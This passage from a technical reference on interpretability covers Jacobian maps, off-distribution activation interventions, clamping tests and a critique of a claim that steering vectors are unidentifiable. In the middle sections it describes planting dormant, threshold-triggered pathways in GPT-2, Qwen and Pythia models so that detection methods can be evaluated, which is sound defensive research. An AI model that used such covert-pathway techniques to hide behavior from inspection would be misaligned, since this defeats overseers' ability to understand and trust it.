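| 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 2.5 | 2.31 | 2.20 | 2.31 |
| −2 | −0.24 | −1.76 | −2.60 |

The frozen map is exact at x = 2 but inaccurate for even a small change in x. The derivative predicts the small change well, but multiplying it by the input gives 2.18 instead of the correct output, 1.76. For the same reason, the ordinary Jacobian fails to reproduce outputs in Golden's experiments. Neither the frozen map nor the derivative predicts the output at x = −2.

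Freezing also changes the null space, and can both remove directions from it and add them. Small changes along the state itself don't affect RMSNorm's output, but they do when its divisor is frozen. In attention, a component that affects only the keys can change where a head attends, but it has no effect when the attention weights are frozen.

Golden found that very few directions dominated the maps. In Qwen 3 4B, the map for the first token of a short phrase had an average stable rank of 1.01. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one squared, so a value of 1 means that only one singular value is nonzero. The low stable rank describes how one output can be reconstructed, but the model may still respond to changes in the other directions.

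Golden writes that the map is valid only at the exact input and is very different a short distance away. Golden considers this less important for ordinary use because real inputs are always whole tokens. Steering, however, creates states between and beyond those that real tokens produce.

### How far interventions leave the natural distribution

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common interventions move activations from their natural distribution. They added mean differences to activations in Llama 3 8B Instruct, replaced activations in the same model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapped learned subspaces in another Llama-based model. They compared natural and changed activations using the earth mover's distance, the average distance that one set of points must move to match another. For all three interventions, this distance was greater than that between two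 sets of natural activations.

Even swapping coordinates between natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose natural states fill a disk of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk, 1.41 from its center. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this problem. Swapping values between natural states is a better control than adding an arbitrary vector, but the resulting combination may still be new to the model.

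Moving activations off their natural distribution isn't always harmful. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it lies in the behavioral null space of the function under study, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or changes behavior in untested contexts. Their four-dimensional circuit and the mixed direction found by Makelov and colleagues are both pernicious. Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. If adding a component changes the output through a hidden pathway, the component isn't safe to steer along, but it may still be true that the model doesn't use it on natural inputs.

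Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any departure outside the null space and testing the intervention in different contexts. They also trained a subspace search to keep the states it changes closer to natural ones, which cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 in a small synthetic task without reducing accuracy. They caution that hidden pathways may remain even when departures are smaller, and later experiments support this.

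### Pathways planted in real models

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether any measurement can identify interventions that work through hidden pathways. Normally nobody knows which interventions do this, so Liu and Chen planted such pathways in four models (GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B) and ran 1,405,500 interventions.

Each planted unit had a threshold just above the highest input it received on any test prompt, so the units stayed off and didn't change the models' answers. An intervention that pushed a later layer's input past a threshold could switch a unit on and change the answer. In one task, the model chose "he" or "she" after a sentence about a person such as a king, and in the other it chose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject.

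There were four kinds of pathways. The first consisted of new units, the second drove one existing neuron, and the third spread its effect over 64 existing neurons. These three pushed individual units outside their natural ranges. The fourth spread its effect over 128 neurons but kept each one within its natural range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

After each successful intervention, the researchers switched the planted pathways off. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They scored each detection method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one. Chance is 0.5. The table gives the range of average scores across the models:

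| Method | Kind of pathway | "He" or "she" | "Is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from nearby natural states | All | 0.21–0.46 | 0.20–0.62 |
| Mahalanobis distance | All | 0.32–0.73 | 0.28–0.82 |
| Clamping | Units leave their range | 0.82–0.94 | 0.88–1.00 |
| Clamping | Units stay in range | 0.39–0.70 | 0.63–0.94 |
| Projection, then clamping | Units stay in range | 0.48–0.85 | 0.75–0.90 |

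On the gender task, distance from nearby natural states was worse than chance at distinguishing genuine successes from interventions that used planted pathways, for every model. The interventions that used planted pathways tended to lie closer to natural states. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change was often enough to trigger a planted pathway, while using the model's own mechanism often took a larger one.

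Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction in units of its natural spread, was inconsistent. This casts doubt on its use in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library that flags suspicious states by this distance. The library then labels a flagged change harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. But a genuine mechanism can also have a large effect, and the library may never flag a change that uses a hidden pathway.

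### The clamping test

Liu and Chen's own method records the natural range of every feed-forward neuron in the later layers on prompts that lead to the same answer. It then repeats the intervention while forcing each neuron to stay within that range. If the preference for the answer largely disappears, the intervention depended on activity outside that range.

The score is the amount by which clamping reduces the logit difference, divided by the typical difference on natural prompts. Suppose an intervention makes the logit for "she" 4 higher than the logit for "he", and clamping reduces this difference to 1. If the typical difference on natural prompts is 3, the score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1.

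The method's high scores on the first three kinds of pathway are partly a result of the design. The researchers defined the correct answer by switching the pathway off, and clamping does almost the same thing for new units, whose natural range is just zero. Pathways that stay in range are the harder test, and ordinary clamping often scored near chance on them. First moving the later activations closer to natural combinations helped in many cases, but the score on the gender task was still only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2.

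The test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the final token position, so it could miss a pathway through attention or at another position. Later layers may compensate for the clamping, which would make the test's score less accurate.

Rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware changed some scores by up to 0.21 and reduced the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66. Small numerical differences evidently affected the searches for directions. Liu and Chen therefore report averages over many configurations, and single results of this kind deserve little confidence.

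### Searches that find hidden pathways

Optimizing an intervention makes hidden pathways more likely to affect its result. In the models with planted pathways, Liu and Chen used distributed alignment search to find directions that changed the answer. On the gender task, when the pathways pushed units out of range, 81% to 100% of the search's successes got most of their effect from those pathways.

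They then excluded from the search the direction it had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions with the most variation. This resembles searching the supposedly unused remainder of a concept vector for an effect. In GPT-2, the search still changed the answer in 12% to 26% of gender examples, and each change came mainly from planted pathways. An effect found this way shows that the remainder can influence the output, but doesn't show that the model normally uses it.

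In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers reduced the share of the unrestricted search's successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. In the restricted search, at least 92% of the gender successes that remained under the penalty still relied on these pathways.

### Results in unmodified models

Planted pathways don't show how often hidden pathways occur naturally. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions had a clamping score above 1. In Pythia-6.9B, the researchers also ran a search that excluded only the original direction and the single most variable one. It still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, but none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. Most likely, the model's normal signal extends beyond the excluded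 directions, and the model ordinarily uses the remainder.

Qwen2.5-7B gave a different result in one setting. On the "is" or "are" task, 49 of 154 successes from the same restricted search scored above 1, as did 47 of 155 when the search excluded four directions instead of one. All of these cases came from changes at the final token after layer 20 and involved normally active neurons that were outside their usual range. Standard interventions at the same place almost never had this effect. Liu and Chen treat the Qwen cases as candidates for hidden pathways, because nobody knows the correct mechanism.

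The low rates elsewhere rule out only some kinds of hidden pathway. When the researchers applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways, they detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that pushed units out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that kept every unit in range.

### A template for reporting a result

A report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and see where the conclusion stops. The entries below describe an invented experiment on the ignored part of a sentiment vector:

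| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and component | Named model version; ignored part of the sentiment vector after layer 10 |
| Reader | All later layers together |
| Inputs | 600 restaurant reviews, independently chosen, up to 500 tokens long |
| Positions | Last token of the review |
| Changes | Deletion, replacement with the average, and additions from −8 to 8 units |
| Outcome and margin | Change in the logit gap between "good" and "bad"; ±0.1, fixed before the test |
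| Average effect at the size with the largest effect | 0.004, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.003 to 0.005 |
| Individual effects | Largest change 0.07; no review exceeded the margin at any size |
| Controls of equal length | Random directions changed the gap by 0.9 on average; the part that the model reads changed it by 1.6 |
| Other measurements | Largest change in any logit, KL divergence, and the change written by each later layer |
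| Unusual activity | Distance from natural states, and clamping scores for any changes in the answer |
| Not tested | Later tokens, other languages, longer reviews and larger additions |
| Conclusion | With 95% confidence, these changes move the gap by more than 0.1 on fewer than 0.5% of such reviews |

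## Re-examining a published claim about steering vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath make one of the broadest claims about ignored components. They argue that you can add any of a large set of vectors to any steering vector without changing what the model does, so you can't tell from its behavior which vector is the right one. Statisticians call a quantity "not identifiable" when the observable data can't determine its value. If the claim is true, a steering vector for politeness might consist mostly of directions unrelated to politeness.

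### The argument and its evidence

Let J(x) be the Jacobian of the logits at prompt x, with respect to the state where the researcher adds the steering vector v. Steering with strength α changes the logits by about αJ(x)v. If a nonzero vector v₀ lies in the null space of J(x), then J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v, so v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect at x. The same holds for any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors share this effect. This is the argument for Proposition 1, which states that steering vectors are not identifiable, even for a researcher who can observe and change the activations of one layer. Under the paper's definition, two vectors are equivalent only if they give the same output for every prompt and strength.

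The experiments use Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper's latest version, dated April 1, 2026, covers five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that ask for opposite styles, such as a professional email about quarterly results and a text to a friend about the same quarter. The steering vector v is the mean difference between the two groups of states. They added a random vector v⊥, perpendicular to v, and compared the generated texts.

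In both models, the average scores with v and with v + v⊥ differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally treat as negligible. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 also had similar effects. The researchers estimated that 86% to 94% of the activation space lies in the null space, and report that adding v⊥ changes the logits less than replacing v with a random vector does. The text scores, logits and geometry all seem to support the same conclusion in two models of different sizes. That conclusion would also explain why different prompts often produce different vectors for the same concept.

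### From one prompt to every prompt

The proof takes v₀ from the null space of a single Jacobian and then states the result for all x. That step requires J(x)v₀ = 0 at every prompt. Suppose a state has two dimensions, the Jacobian is (1 1) at one prompt and (1 −1) at another, and the output is a single number:

| Steering vector | Effect at the first prompt | Effect at the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
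| (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0 |

Each Jacobian has a one-dimensional null space, so identifying the vector requires both prompts. Together they are enough, because (3, 1) is the only vector whose coordinates add up to 4 and whose first coordinate is 2 more than its second.

In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath themselves state the missing condition, that the null spaces at all prompts must have a direction in common. They say this holds when all prompts "probe the same effective output subspace". But a null space consists of input directions, and two Jacobians with the same output space can have different null spaces. In the example, the output is a single number and both Jacobians can produce any value, yet their null spaces have no direction in common. The appendix illustrates the condition with a diagram in which the output depends on the same 139 dimensions of Qwen's states at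 every prompt. This is an assumption, since the researchers didn't compare the null spaces of different prompts.

They also argue that the weights alone determine which directions leave a model's output unchanged at every prompt. This is true, but there may be no such directions. There are none in a model that ends with RMSNorm and an unembedding whose null space is zero. At each prompt, the Jacobian's null space contains only the direction of that prompt's last-layer state, so prompts whose states aren't parallel have no null direction in common.

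The appendix then uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity, to argue that more prompts can't help. If the noise in the logits has variance σ², the information that N prompts give about the part of v along a direction u is

(‖J(x₁)u‖² + … + ‖J(x_N)u‖²)/σ²

This is zero only if every prompt's Jacobian maps u to zero, and it grows with each prompt at which the later layers respond to u. The formula therefore supports the paper's conclusion only if the common null space exists, which is the point in question.

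GPT-2 does have one such direction, the mean direction, which LayerNorm removes. The proposition is therefore exactly true for GPT-2, but it guarantees only a line of equivalent vectors. Llama and Qwen2.5 use RMSNorm, which has no such fixed direction.

Even a common null space would establish equivalence only for small changes, where a linear approximation holds. Venkatesh and Kurapath limit the proposition to this approximation, but they also calculate that the set of equivalent vectors has infinite volume. Most of that volume consists of vectors far too long for the approximation to hold. In a model with RMSNorm, for example, a long enough addition to the state shrinks everything else that the next reader receives.

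### Estimating the size of the null space

Both models have many more vocabulary tokens than residual stream dimensions. The Jacobian of the logits therefore has more rows than columns, so its shape doesn't force it to have a null space. The size of any null space has to be measured.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated how many directions the model reads from the effective rank of the activation covariance over 200 prompts. They didn't measure the Jacobian, and they concede that they haven't proved the link between covariance and what the model reads. A reader can depend on a direction even if the activations vary little along it.

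The number of prompts also limits the result. A covariance computed from 200 states has rank at most 199, because subtracting the average uses up one dimension. At least 3,897 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would therefore look ignored, even if the model uses them.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the residual stream | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Estimated rank | 57 | 139 |
| Null-space fraction in the paper | 0.943 | 0.86 |
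| 1 − rank/1,000 | 0.943 | 0.861 |
| 1 − rank/width | 0.986 | 0.932 |
| Smallest fraction possible with 200 states | 0.951 | 0.903 |

The paper's fractions are smaller than the method could produce for these widths. They match a denominator of 1,000, so someone probably divided by 1,000 instead of the model's width. Another appendix uses the correct widths and gives 70.9 ignored dimensions for each one read in Llama, and 13.7 in Qwen. The error makes the null space look smaller than the estimated ranks imply, so correcting it would strengthen the paper's case if covariance were the right thing to measure.

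Better evidence for a low rank comes from studies that computed Jacobians. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers in Llama 3.1 8B to find how a change at one layer affects the final state. The effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all layers together. In another model, OLMo, training lowered the effective rank for all layers together from about 326 to about 42.

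The study interprets the result for Llama to mean that only about seven input directions survive to the end. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the squared singular values, after dividing them by their sum. It describes how evenly the response is spread over directions, so a low value doesn't mean that the other directions have no effect. If one squared singular value is 100 and a hundred others are 1, the effective rank is 20, although the reader responds to 101 directions. The hundred weaker directions together account for half of the sum of the squared singular values.

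The effective rank can also be low at each prompt but high across prompts, if different prompts make the model sensitive to different directions. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) defines a measure that accounts for this, the effective rank of the average of JᵀJ over inputs. The exact null space of that average contains the directions that every tested Jacobian maps to zero, which is what Proposition 1 requires.

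The overlap between the Jacobians' null spaces can feasibly be computed for models of the size that Venkatesh and Kurapath used. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computed exact Jacobians from the middle block to the last one in four models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Its 96 prompts included Wikipedia text in six languages, computer code, mathematics and dialogue. The same computation could be run on the prompts from the steering experiment. Adding up the resulting matrices JᵀJ would show whether their null spaces overlap.

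### What the logit distances show

The logit test should be more sensitive than scores for generated text. It compares two distances:

R = (change in the logits when v⊥ is added to v) / (change in the logits when v is replaced by a random vector)

All the vectors have the same length. Venkatesh and Kurapath treat R below 1 as evidence that the model tends to ignore v⊥. For formality in Qwen, steering with v moves the logits by 43.73, adding v⊥ moves them by a further 40.93, and R is about 0.71.

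The following calculation is original to this reference. Adding v⊥ moves the state by ‖v‖, because v⊥ is as long as v. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to v, so by Pythagoras, replacing v with a random vector of the same length moves the state by about √2‖v‖. A reader that responds equally to every direction, and so has no null space, would give R = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

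Real readers respond more to some directions than to others. Let B be the distance that v moves the logits and P the distance that a typical random vector of the same length moves them. The two shifts in the logits are unrelated, so their squares add on average:

R ≈ P/√(B² + P²)

With B = 43.73 and P = 40.93, the formula predicts a denominator of about 59.9. An R of 0.71 implies the measured value was about 58. In all ten combinations of model and trait, the measured denominator is within 15% of the predicted value.

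R is below 1 in this formula whenever v has any effect, so finding R < 1 doesn't support a null space. The value of R doesn't reveal the null space's size either:

| Reader | Effect of v | Effect of v⊥ | Effect of replacing v | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all dimensions equally | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Reads 57 of 4,096 dimensions; v is typical | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Reads 57 of 4,096 dimensions; v lies entirely in them | 1 | 0.12 | 1.01 | 0.12 |

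R falls well below 0.71 only if v has a much larger effect than a random vector. Llama's ratios range from 0.47 to 0.68, which by the formula means that a random perpendicular vector moved the logits 53% to 93% as far as the steering vector did. The steering vectors therefore point in more sensitive directions than random ones, but random vectors clearly affect the logits too.

An earlier version of the paper, which tested formality, politeness and humor, reports an R of 0.90 for humor in Qwen. The formula then implies that random vectors moved the logits about twice as far as the humor vector, which is evidence of a weak steering vector. In the same version, v and v + v⊥ led to the same next token in 81% to 96% of cases, whereas equivalent vectors would do so every time. It would also help to know how often the steered and unsteered models produce the same next token, because a weak steering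 vector may leave most next tokens unchanged.

### What the text scores can detect

The small differences in the text scores may have a simpler cause than a null space. In the main test, v⊥ has length 1, so how far it turns v depends on the length of v. If v has length 5, adding v⊥ turns it by only 11 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.98), and similar effects would be unsurprising in any model. If v also has length 1, the angle is 45 degrees and the test is much more demanding.

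The earlier version describes a different rule, in which the researchers chose the size of the added part so that the new vector was about as long as v. Adding a perpendicular vector always increases the length, so this rule allows only short additions unless the sum is then scaled down. If the new vector may be at most 1% longer than v, the added part can be at most 14% as long as v.

A unit vector may also be small compared with the state. In Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, the average state length is 12. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a state of that length by only about 5 degrees, too little to have much effect in most directions. The logit test added longer vectors, equal in length to v, and these moved the logits nearly as far as steering did.

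The scores may respond too little to steering. The earlier version scored texts by counting words typical of each style and combining the counts with features such as sentence length. It also reports that steering with v⊥ alone was 96% to 102% as effective as steering with v. The abstract of the workshop version, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, presents a similar figure, 95% to 100%, as a main result.

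This result contradicts the null-space explanation. If v⊥ had no effect on the model, its effectiveness when used alone should be close to 0%. The result is also hard to reconcile with the later version's account, in which the part of v⊥ that the model reads disturbs the output without pushing any trait in a consistent direction. A random vector is unlikely to make text formal, polite or funny as reliably as a vector built for the purpose. More likely, the texts scored about the same with any vector, and perhaps with none.

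Other figures in the earlier version support this. It reports that formality scores with v and v + v⊥ differed by less than 0.022 in Qwen, or less than 2.5% of the score. The scores must then have been around 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, so steering had little room to raise them. The authors mention such ceiling effects when they explain the low correlations between scores. But a ceiling also makes differences between vectors look small, which weakens the evidence for equivalence.

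Comparing texts generated with v to texts generated without steering would show whether the difference between v and v + v⊥ is large. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations is minor if v raises the formality score by two standard deviations, but it is as large as the whole effect of steering if v raises the score by only 0.1. In either case, a claim of equivalence needs a margin and enough texts to rule out differences larger than that margin.

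*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) made a similar comparison, also with mean-difference vectors. Across 109 combinations of settings, the vectors moved behavior in the intended direction by 0.124 on average (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144). Three kinds of control vectors had average effects near zero: random vectors of the same length, vectors computed after shuffling the examples' labels, and vectors chosen to disturb the output on unrelated prompts as strongly as the steering vectors did. The study didn't add random vectors to working ones, so it doesn't test Proposition 1. But it suggests that random vectors don't normally work as well as real steering vectors when the measurement can detect steering.

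Venkatesh and Kurapath also found larger differences in some of their own tests. When they compared v and v + v⊥ in several settings, such as medical topics or tweets, some effect sizes in the latest version of the paper were near 0.7 even on the standard prompts, well above the paper's threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.7 means that the average text from one vector scores higher than 76% of the texts from the other.

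In the earlier version, the same comparison on standard prompts in Llama gave effect sizes of 0.30 for formality, 0.37 for politeness and 0.29 for humor, about two to four times those in its main test. Longer added vectors or noise could explain the gap. If the effect sizes are recorded without their signs, two groups of 20 texts will show an average effect of about 0.25 even with no real difference. The larger values therefore don't prove that v⊥ matters, but they aren't evidence of equivalence either.

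The choice of random vectors also affects how hard the test is. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares three kinds. Vectors drawn uniformly from all directions match a steering vector only in length. Vectors drawn from the eight directions in which activations vary most are closer to changes the model normally encounters. The third kind is computed from the same pairs of examples as the steering vector, but the sign of each pair's difference is flipped at random before averaging. It may still contain the concept, because if every pair had the same difference, their average after the flips would be a multiple of the original vector.

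Venkatesh and Kurapath used vectors of the first kind, made perpendicular to v. Perpendicular vectors from the eight most variable directions would test more strictly whether the model ignores the added vector.

### Vectors that point in different directions

The two vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 are 123 degrees apart, so they are closer to perpendicular than to opposite, although this pair looks like the most striking evidence because each vector seems to undo part of the other.

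Their similar effects would be consistent with a large null space. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and the same first-order effect at some prompt. They then share a read part and differ only in their ignored parts. If the read part makes up a share s of each vector's squared length, their cosine similarity is at least s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1, reached when the ignored parts point in opposite directions. A cosine of −0.54 therefore requires s to be at most 0.23, so at least 77% of each vector's squared length would have to lie in the null space. Computing the Jacobian at that prompt could confirm or rule this out.

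Another possible explanation is that one of the vectors comes from principal component analysis. Its sign would then be arbitrary, because the method finds a line and doesn't determine which end stands for more of the trait. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) deals with this by aligning the signs of principal directions before steering with them. Reversing one vector here would change the cosine to 0.54, which is much less surprising for two vectors that represent the same trait.

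An insensitive score could also make the two vectors look alike. Steering with −v would test this, because to first order −v has the opposite effect on the logits from v, whatever the size of the null space. If the texts generated with −v still got about the same score, the score couldn't show that any two vectors are equivalent.

### What behavior can't identify

Part of the paper's conclusion holds even without its proof, since different vectors can produce the same behavior when behavior is measured coarsely. For example, one vector might make a model avoid contractions and another might make it write longer sentences. A formality score that counts both features could rate the two sets of texts equally, even though both vectors affect the model and the logits differ at almost every token.

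Experiments with different extraction methods fit this weaker claim. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* built steering vectors from seven types of prompts. The vectors often pointed in different directions, but all seven types had the intended effect on average. The effects varied widely between samples and were often the opposite of the intended one, so two vectors with the same average effect don't necessarily have the same effect on each text.

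*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studied vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect how it reached its answer. In Gemma-3 12B, vectors from two sets of test questions, and one from pooled questions, had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.91 with each other. A vector from a third set aligned with none of them but worked on questions from one of the other sets. It was added at layer 3, much earlier than most of the others. Later layers may have turned it into something similar to the other vectors, which they could do only by reading it.

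What is identifiable also depends on what the researcher can observe. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume access to the activations of one layer, which is enough to calculate the mean difference directly and to tell v from v + v₀ by looking at the altered states. But their definition of equivalence compares only the outputs, so the proposition is about what can be identified from outputs.

Activations can help identify a vector, given assumptions about how concepts appear in them. The workshop abstract mentions statistical independence and sparsity, and the earlier version leaves testing such assumptions to future work. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues use sparsity in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*. They learn steering directions from differences between activations when several concepts change at once, and try to describe each difference using only a few directions.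 This can favor one vector over another even if both have the same effect on the output, but the choice is reliable only to the extent that concepts are sparse.
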